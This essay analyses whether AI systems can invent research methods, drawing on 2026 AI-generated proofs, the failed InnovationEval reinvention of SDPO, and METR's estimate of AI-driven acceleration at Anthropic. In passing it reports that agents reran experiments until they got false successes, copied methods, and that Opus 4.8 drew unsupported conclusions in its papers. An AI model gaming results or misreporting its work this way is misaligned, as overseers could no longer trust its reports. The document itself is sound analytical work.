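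Boden would probably call this combining. The compression may turn out to be a new technique, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the code in the Unique Games proof. The combination was still far from the expected one. Researchers in geometric complexity theory had spent decades preparing advanced tools from algebraic geometry for this problem, and neither proof uses them. Aaronson also thinks that diagonalization lets the proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier, a theorem that rules out a large class of techniques for results of this sort. This gives some support to the first premise in its original form, since one family of existing methods may have been unable to succeed.

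### How fast computers can multiply matrices

The third case produced an algorithm as well as a proof, which brings it closer to machine learning. The exponent ω describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. If the size doubles, the work rises by a factor of about 2^ω.

| Result | Upper limit on ω | Growth in work when the size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 8 times |
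| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Best in 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| Best in 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | 2.3712 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

The six improvements between 2010 and 2024 together lowered the limit by 0.0024. OpenAI's October result lowered it by 0.12, fifty times as much. Aaronson describes its approach as completely different from the earlier ones.

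Then, on November 24, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, so no further improvement is possible. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the existence of a proof more shocking than the value. He had not expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought 9/4 might stand but had never considered that anyone could prove it optimal.

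This problem also left more for the solver to decide than the other two did. Khot and Valiant had written down the statements to be proved, but nobody had proposed 9/4 as the value of ω. Whoever or whatever chose to aim for a lower limit went against the prevailing opinion, and the models in the survey by Bao and colleagues almost never did that.

### How much people contributed

The second premise also requires that no person supplied the new method. People certainly supplied the problems, and posing a problem can itself be a conceptual innovation. For example, Valiant had to define VP and VNP before anyone could state a conjecture about them.

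The best evidence about the methods themselves comes from a different result. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and researchers had wanted a non-random algorithm with this property for decades. The three say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual intervention from them. They checked the argument and then simplified it.

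In other cases the human contribution is harder to separate from the AI's. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how, hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge that built on a programme started by two other mathematicians.

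Proofs also tend to look less strange once people have worked through them. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), four researchers divide an AI-discovered proof about quantum computing into four main steps and connect each one to existing literature. Someone judging the proof when it first appeared would probably have rated it as more novel. But as with the transformer, such precedents do not make the proof unoriginal.

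OpenAI's October release also shows how often such attempts fail. It contained solutions to 372 problems, fewer than 10% of those OpenAI had given its system, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The failures don't make the successes less inventive, but they affect the comparison with InnovationEval, because a system that solves one problem in ten will usually fail a test consisting of a single problem.

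Experts disagree about how far this ability extends. Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP "requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". He admits that in 2022 he did not imagine AI finding proofs within five years. The VP ≠ VNP result did not change his mind, and in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) he maintains that nobody has a good approach. Aaronson now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. The argument here does not depend on solving P versus NP, the hardest problem left in their field. The Unique Games code is enough to make it very likely that AI can invent a mathematical proof method.

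### Checking a proof and testing a training method

Finding out whether a training method works is much harder than checking a formal proof. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and it gives the same result each time. Testing a training method gives only a noisy estimate of how well it works.

| | Proof in Lean | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Valid or invalid | A difference between noisy averages |
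| Repeating the test | Same result | Different result with each seed |
| Scope | Every case the theorem covers | The models, data and budget tested |
| Cost of one test | Computing time for the check | 72 GPU-hours per configuration in the main SDPO experiments |

Exact checking makes large searches practical. Suppose four in a thousand ideas are good, and a test passes all of those along with 5% of the useless ones. Of every thousand ideas, about 54 will pass, and 50 of those will be useless. If the test is a proof checker, only the good ones pass, so a system can generate thousands of candidates without accumulating false successes. False successes did accumulate, on a small scale, when Sol and Fable 5 kept rerunning their experiments.

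Proof checking also allows long chains of reasoning, because a proof can rest on thousands of checked steps without losing certainty. By contrast, if a researcher relies on 50 experimental conclusions, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge used Anthropic's models to obtain a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis whose Lean version runs to 17.4 million lines.

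Mathematical proofs can also be difficult to check. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and even obvious facts can be laborious to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a simple combination of operations that plainly runs in a reasonable time, but proving this in Lean is very complicated. Some manuscripts in OpenAI's October release had no Lean proof. Huxiu reports that the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day and patched 14 more because of sign errors. Still, those errors came to light within a day, whereas nine months passed between the SDPO paper's main coding result and the present doubts about whether it carries over to new problems. Those doubts also rest on further noisy experiments.

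Mathematics is the harder test in one respect, because partial progress is difficult to score. An agent in a speedrun can raise its score a little at a time, whereas half a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be worth nothing. Lean can confirm a finished proof but cannot determine whether an unfinished approach is promising. The proofs therefore show that AI can succeed without a score that rises gradually. This weakens one explanation for the failures in InnovationEval, that language models cannot find a single decisive idea when partial versions of it bring no reward.

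A better explanation may be that an agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether a training method will succeed. All the facts needed for a proof follow from the definitions, so a model can in principle reach the answer by thinking for long enough. SDPO's success depended on how trained networks respond to error messages, and on whether a slow-moving teacher would stop training from diverging. No theory predicts such things reliably. Fortnow remarks in passing that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". A machine-learning researcher with a good idea must therefore still test it in experiments.

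### A fixed statement and an open aim

Mathematicians working on a conjecture know exactly what they have to prove, whereas the inventor of a training method must first work out what is wrong with the current one. OpenAI's system had Khot's conjecture as its target, and two decades of research had made clear why it mattered. GRPO's users had no comparable statement that a model should learn from its own error messages.

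This difference matters a great deal for ordinary research, but it explains only part of the InnovationEval result. Epoch AI set the goal and left the agents to choose the diagnosis and the mechanism, and a system that proves a conjecture also has to choose its mechanism. The difference is even smaller for the matrix-multiplication result, because the value to be proved was unknown.

The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what would count as an answer, and the 2026 proofs don't show that AI does this well. Opus 4.8 had no program to check its two papers and reject every unsupported conclusion. Such a check would at least have signaled that the model needed to start again.

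### Stronger models and larger efforts

Some of the contrast between AI's results in mathematics and in machine learning comes from comparing different models. Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof came from an internal research model, as Kowal (2026) reports in *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat*. The proof that Blanc and colleagues explain also came from a non-public Anthropic model, working within another company's research system. Sol and Fable 5, which failed the reinvention test, were older public models. Their failure cannot show how the stronger models would have done, and nobody has published such a test of those models.

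But model strength is unlikely to explain everything. Khanna and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Astra, which is publicly available, though newer than Sol. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* provides a closer comparison. It credits Alpöge and Claude Fable with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by direct calculation. A model from the same family as Fable 5 therefore helped settle a problem on a famous list, while Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain. This suggests that the type of problem matters as well as the model, though a person helped with the counterexample and nobody measured how much.

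Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic limited its effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", according to model documentation quoted by METR. The documentation's examples are pretraining pipelines, distributed training and chip design. The restriction probably had little effect on the reinvention test, since post-training is not among those examples and Fable 5 did extremely well in the optimizer speedrun. But we can't rule out an effect from the scores alone.

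### Where discovery has sped up

METR's note compares whole fields to avoid judging AI by its most famous successes. It looks for changes in the rate of public discovery since the start of 2026, whether people or AI made the discoveries. The clearest change was in computer security. Reported flaws in cURL, a common program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. In the encryption library OpenSSL, they rose from 6 to 39 by early August. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so checking is again fairly easy. But the number of flaws that attackers actually used grew much more slowly, which suggests that counts of discoveries overstate their importance.

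METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint site roughly doubled between January and July, but three AI-assisted solutions to problems from well-known lists of open problems were only weak evidence of acceleration. In optimisation, METR examined seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 speedruns, a chess engine, file compression and the matrix-multiplication exponent, and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

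Later proofs have made two parts of this comparison out of date. METR counted only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as solved, but AI has since solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. METR also found no acceleration in progress on the matrix-multiplication exponent, where humans had proved every advance. Within about three months, OpenAI had made the largest improvement in decades and then resolved the question.

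Of METR's seven optimisation series, only the exponent advances by proof. In the other six, people have to run programs and measure the results. That fits the view that exact checking and pure reasoning account for much of AI's success in mathematics, but the pattern is based on a single series. File compression also has an exact score, and its record has not improved since October 2023, perhaps because few people have spent much on it.

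METR offers other explanations for the differences between fields. Companies may have spent far more on finding security flaws, models may have had more training in some fields than in others, and the records may be incomplete. Secrecy is a particular problem for machine learning because a company whose AI invents a better training method has a commercial reason to keep it private, whereas a company that proves a famous theorem has good reason to publish it. Public records could therefore show little acceleration in training methods even if AI had already invented several.

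## Can AI speed up AI research without inventing new concepts?

Agents could make AI research much faster without inventing any methods. Much of the work is writing code, running experiments and tuning recipes, and agents are good at raising scores this way. The failures on InnovationEval hardly matter for forecasts if most progress comes from such work, but if progress depends on new concepts, they suggest a limit that faster coding won't remove.

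Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. Such a system would surely have to invent methods. But they shortened their forecast because of an estimate of how fast one company's models were improving. A company can improve its models faster even if its people still come up with all the ideas.

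### What METR measured at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

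Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how the estimate varies with the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
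| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that without the unreleased models, the data would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

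METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If we divide the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues also use. Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would include any valuable training method an agent had invented.

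Even the full evidence might not show who had the ideas, because the index rises by the same amount whether an agent thought of a method or only coded a person's idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It describes engineers directing and reviewing the work instead of typing it. That is a large change in how people carry out research, but people could still be choosing what to try.

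An AI agent that codes superbly but never has an original idea could be enough to meet the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes this threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

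### Two rival explanations

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

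software progress ∝ L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. If agents double the labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles. The labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that AI deserves some credit for the compute too, since the company bought it because agents could make use of it.

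The other explanation is that the speedup came from a human idea, which was to use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers turned to these reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the same cause may have reached Anthropic later.

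The timing is a problem for this account. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, many months before the break, so the account only works if Anthropic scaled up the training late. But METR itself thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The 2024 break is also hard to attribute to agents, because they were too weak at the time to do much research.

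### Pretraining loss and algorithmic progress

In September, Lambert asked Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at Epoch AI, what the companies might know that outsiders don't. Denain suggested that their pretraining teams might have seen a sudden rise in compute multipliers, which measure how much compute a new recipe saves. But he doubted that the companies' alarm was evidence of such a rise (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Two months later, OpenAI published a related measure that had changed sharply.

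This measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the next-token loss, −log π, averaged over the tokens of a text. OpenAI reported it for 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

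A lower loss can come from more compute, better data or a better method, and the curve does not show which. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the default explanation should be ordinary human work. OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI first fixed its pretraining and then caught up using compute it already had. gw does not claim this is definitely true, but it fits a sudden break better than a gradual improvement in agents would.

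Loss has been falling faster, but broader measures of capability have not shown a matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. The loss measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It therefore can't show whether humans or AI have improved that stage of training, which includes SDPO.

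Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated their compute. But *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, found that in earlier years growth in compute had contributed even more than better algorithms.

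Kaplan's account makes research more important, but it is equally consistent with both views of what research consists of. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. This includes new architectures, but also better learning rates, cleaner data and bug fixes. Agents could supply nearly all of this progress or very little of it, depending on how much comes from each kind of change.

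### Many small improvements or a few large ideas

Small improvements compound, so seventy improvements of 1% each double efficiency (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2.0) without requiring a new concept. The best public evidence that such improvements can produce large gains is the NanoGPT speedrun, where shallow and moderate records produced most of the speedup. If training at the leading companies is similar, agents can already make the kinds of improvements that produce most of the gains there.

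Progress on NanoGPT may not resemble progress at the frontier. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* warns that training so small a model differs from frontier pretraining, and that the record includes only ideas that worked. Crediting each record only with its immediate gain also favours small improvements. For example, the Muon optimizer arrived with the third record, and later contestants could refine it. Their refinements count as separate small improvements, although they would not exist without Muon.

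Reasoning models are the best recent evidence that large ideas matter. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Still, one change in what models learn from seems to have nearly doubled the pace of the whole field, and tuning the older training method would not have led to that change.

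A defender of small improvements can accept this and point out that the change also required a lot of ordinary work, such as building the training problems, writing the checkers and keeping the runs stable. Agents can do much of this work. The two views are therefore less opposed than they seem, since a large idea makes further gains possible and small improvements achieve them. The disagreement is about how many gains are still available from existing ideas, and whether people will come up with new large ideas fast enough for agents to keep finding improvements.

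Other sceptics think the bottleneck is judgement on questions without a clear answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they don't assume that automation will lead to superintelligence.

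*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 20, provides some support. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's test suite. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

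The result on evaluations matters to the case for small improvements because an agent that works by raising a score needs somebody to provide a score worth raising. TasteVal found the best model ahead of human experts at experimental judgement on a fixed problem, but that skill doesn't replace deciding what to measure. If agents can't design useful evaluations, people have to keep turning open questions into well-posed problems, and that becomes a larger part of their work as everything else gets faster.

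Lambert and Denain differ more in which way they lean than in how they read the evidence. Denain was most struck by a figure on OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, which was doubling every month. The growth may partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT, which the figure left out. Denain did not think the published data were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent, but thought the public case was enough to take the possibility seriously. Lambert, who places Denain a step closer to the faster scenarios, wondered how much of the growing alarm came from evidence and how much from changes in the companies' culture. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data, which came out after they spoke, have strengthened the case that progress has sped up, but neither shows that an agent's idea was the cause.

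### A simple calculation

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. Agents take over 80 days of the work and do it ten times faster, in 8 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project now takes 28 days and research goes 100/28 ≈ 3.6 times faster. If the agents needed no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed five. In general it is

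speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that agents take over and s is how many times faster they do it.

| Share agents take over | Agents 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once agents are fast, making them faster adds little, and increasing the share of the work they can do matters far more. Agents that did 90% of the work at ten times the old speed would make the whole process 5.3 times as fast, which is more than infinitely fast agents could achieve by doing 80% of it.

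AI agents would need to speed up only a modest share of research work to explain the acceleration that METR credits to AI. If they did 45% of the work twelve times faster, research would go 1.7 times faster, even if people still came up with every idea. The measured acceleration is therefore not evidence for or against agents' ability to invent.

The calculation assumes that progress keeps pace with research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, objects that agents speed up only the work, while every experiment draws on the same limited compute. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. With compute unchanged, making research work 3.6 times faster makes progress only 3.6^0.55 ≈ 2.0 times faster, and the limit of five falls to 2.4. Progress at 1.7 times the old pace would require 2.6 times as much labour, so agents would have to take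 over at least 62% of the work. The same measurement therefore implies a larger role for agents when limited compute is taken into account. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the source of the formula, considered a fourfold gain very unlikely for Anthropic's staff at the time.

The calculation also assumes that people and agents take turns, but a researcher can start another project while the agents work. Each project then takes up only 20 days of the researcher's time, so with enough agents and compute the speed-up would be close to 5 instead of 3.6. However, people will probably have to check the agents' work, judging by the write-ups that Sol and Fable 5 produced on InnovationEval. If checking adds 10 days, the original project takes 38 days and the speed-up falls to 2.6.

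The two sides would disagree most about whether agents' work can replace human work. In the calculation, every project needs 20 days of human work, whatever the agents do. Someone who thinks progress comes from small improvements would reply that a company can skip some of the hard thinking and run many more cheap experiments instead. Someone who thinks it comes from large ideas would answer that no number of tuning runs would have produced the transformer. They might add that 20 days is an average, and that an important new idea could take years however quickly agents do everything else.

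Finally, the calculation holds the agents' share of the work fixed, but better models take over more of it and may help build still better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and some methods may show their value only in larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones.

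Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, partly because ideas get harder to find. In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain leads to a further gain r times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

times the first gain, as long as r is below 1. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only 11% to 25%. At r = 0.9 the total would be ten times the first gain, and at 1 or above it would have no limit. Naam wrote in September and saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later estimate weakens that observation, but a doubling of pace is still a long way from a loop that sustains itself.

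Whether the loop gets stronger depends partly on the work that people still do. If agents learn to diagnose a method's weakness and devise a new method, the human share shrinks and the limit of five disappears. Otherwise the limit stays, and agents spend more and more of their time waiting for people.

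## What does a failed reinvention establish?

How long AI research goes on waiting for people depends partly on what to conclude from the failure of Sol and Fable 5 to match SDPO. Someone could cite it in support of any of four claims:

1. This run failed.
2. This model rarely succeeds under these conditions.
3. This model cannot do it.
4. AI of this kind cannot do it.

Each claim needs far more evidence than the one before. A score and the transcript are enough to show that a run failed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because ambiguous wording or an unlucky generation could have caused it. The paper is describing single benchmark questions, but a project that takes thousands of GPU-hours has many more chances for such accidents.

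Showing that a model rarely succeeds requires repeating the whole project many times with the same prompt, tools and budget. Showing that it cannot succeed also requires varying them, since identical runs share any flaw in the setup. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines "cannot" by the success rate within a compute budget. A problem is out of reach if the rate is practically zero and within reach if it exceeds a chosen threshold. Problems that the model solves occasionally fall in between.

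The claim that AI of this kind cannot invent a training method covers models that nobody has tested, including stronger ones that nobody has built yet. No number of failures would prove it without some theory of why they happen, though one clear success would refute it. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, for example, the models that answered directly produced a narrow range of hypotheses, but the reasoning models did not. Anyone who had tested only the first group might have concluded that language models in general have this limitation.

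### What two failures exclude

If a model succeeds in each attempt with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, n failures exclude every success rate that would make such a series less than 5% likely, which means every rate above

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table assumes InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt.

| Failures without a success | Success rates excluded | GPU-hours |
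|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% | 3,000 |
| 2 | Above 78% | 6,000 |
| 10 | Above 26% | 30,000 |
| 59 | Above 5% | 177,000 |
| 299 | Above 1% | 897,000 |

If we count Sol and Fable 5 as two attempts by the same kind of system, their failures rule out only success rates above 78%. An agent that matches SDPO three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about one time in sixteen. If we treat the models separately, each model's single failure rules out almost no success rates.

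Ruling out a success rate above 5% takes 59 failed attempts in a row. Those attempts would use more computing than the whole reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, and would cost about $440,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price in Jaffe and Sherburn's accounts.

A low success rate is also less of a handicap for software than for a person, because a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. A model with a 5% success rate has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, this kind of calculation is biased when the success rate comes from a small sample. In the extreme case of two attempts that both fail, the observed rate is zero, so the calculation would predict no success however many attempts the model makes.

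A 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise the success. If a reviewer notices one good method in five, the chance of finding one falls to 63%. If the reviewer notices all of them but also passes 5% of the failures, about half of the methods that pass will be failures. A gain as large as SDPO's would be clear from the score alone. But someone has to judge a new idea that has not yet produced a large gain, and Evans reports that automated judges agree only weakly with expert scientists. Automated judging may improve, since a small model trained on the scientists' own ratings did up to 27% better than the strongest existing models.

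### Starting from even odds

The confidence limits above don't tell us how likely it is that a model has the ability. That also depends on how likely it seemed before the test. Suppose the odds were even, that able models succeed in a share s of attempts, and that other models never do. After two failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(able) = (1 − s)² / (1 + (1 − s)²)

If able models succeed 30% of the time, the probability that a model is able to reinvent the method after failing twice is 0.49/1.49 ≈ 33%. If they succeed 90% of the time, it is 0.01/1.01 ≈ 1%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, that the model was equally likely to be able or unable beforehand, and that unable models always fail.

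| Success rate of able models | After 2 failures | After 10 failures | After 59 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 33% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 47% | 37% | 5% |

The same two failures could therefore be nearly conclusive evidence or almost no evidence, depending on a rate that nobody has measured. The lower rates seem more plausible for research of this kind, because the parts of SDPO were available for over a year and hardly anyone combined them.

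How much a failure should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed beforehand. If models that have the ability succeed 30% of the time, someone who was 80% sure a model had it would still be 66% sure after two failures, while someone who was 20% sure would drop to 11%. People who disagreed before InnovationEval can therefore reasonably continue to disagree.

Sol and Fable 5 failed by a wide margin, which these figures don't reflect. But the margin may not measure how close they came to reinventing SDPO, because half of the idea can bring no gain at all. The transcripts are better evidence of that. They contain copied methods and repeated runs rather than a promising idea that needed more time.

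### One target, chosen because it had worked

Owen and Bye tested the models against a single human discovery. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes how little can be learned from a small set of problems. AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved, so systems with very different abilities would have received the same score. Similarly, if SDPO is far beyond current agents, a model that could invent easier methods would fail the test just as a model that could invent nothing would.

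Testing more targets would help a great deal, as a study of older discoveries shows. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind OPSD, used 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They first trained three small open models to stop reproducing what they had learned about an algorithm, a procedure called unlearning. Each model then had 128 attempts at programming problems that call for that algorithm.

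Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without a hint. For a single model, 128 failures exclude success rates above about 2.3%, a far tighter limit than two failures give. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings but none of the six with high ratings. This difference is more informative than the limit on a single model's success rate, and a test with only one algorithm could not have shown it.

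Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had worked, which raises a different problem. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 post-training algorithms in one framework, compared eight of them at four model sizes, and found that the ranking of those eight changed with size. A tester who picks a method with a clear lead in a given setting is selecting one of many methods after seeing the results.

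Suppose fifty methods have true gains averaging 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. The best will gain about 5.5 points. An agent that invents as well as the typical inventor of the fifty would gain 1 point, only 18% of the best method's gain. These numbers are made up, and their closeness to Sol's 15% is a coincidence, but selecting the best method does have this effect. The same error occurs in the agents' repeated runs, except that here it works against the agent.

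Epoch AI could hardly have avoided this bias, because it needed a target that it knew to be possible. The agents also benefited from some selection, since they could try many things and submit the best. The field's best results are the right comparison for judging whether agents could replace the field of human researchers, but the bias matters for judging whether an agent is as inventive as a person.

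### No people with the same budget

Nobody gave human researchers InnovationEval's starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours to see how often they would match SDPO. If one in twenty would have succeeded, an equally capable agent would fail twice in a row 90% of the time, so two failures would not be a sign of a human advantage. If eighteen in twenty would have succeeded, an equally capable agent would fail twice only 1% of the time.

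On TasteVal, none of the AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a new structural component, and neither did about 1,600 experiments within the best runs, including failed and rejected ones. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks or the 40-hour compute limit may explain the result. Without the human comparison, the AI result would look like a defect of language models. People could still be much more inventive than the models, but the comparison provides no evidence that they are. If each of the 24 experts made one submission, finding no new components among them rules out only human rates above about 12%.

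METR's *RE-Bench*, an earlier set of seven research tasks, likewise gave people and agents the same starting solutions, machines and ways to score their progress. The same comparison would be much harder for a discovery like SDPO. Hübotter spent about half a year on it, and even a thousand hours at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn count for salary would cost $119,000 per person, before any computing. The human participants would also need to be unaware of the answer. By October 2026, nearly all specialists in post-training must have heard of self-distillation, and people, unlike models, have no documented knowledge cutoff.

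The comparison also has to hold some resource equal, and the choice of resource affects who wins. TasteVal gave experts and agents equal GPU-hours, but an expert's run cost 32 times as much as one with Opus 5.5, so an agent could have made dozens of attempts for the same money.

A company that wants to know whether agents can produce the next SDPO without its research staff only needs to know that the agents did not reinvent SDPO. Claiming that people have an ability the agents lack would also require a human control group.

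### Prompts and tools that may hide an ability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show what an AI system can do but not what it cannot do. Their best example is a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better software around the model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) likewise argues that negative claims are "only as good as the effort spent asking".

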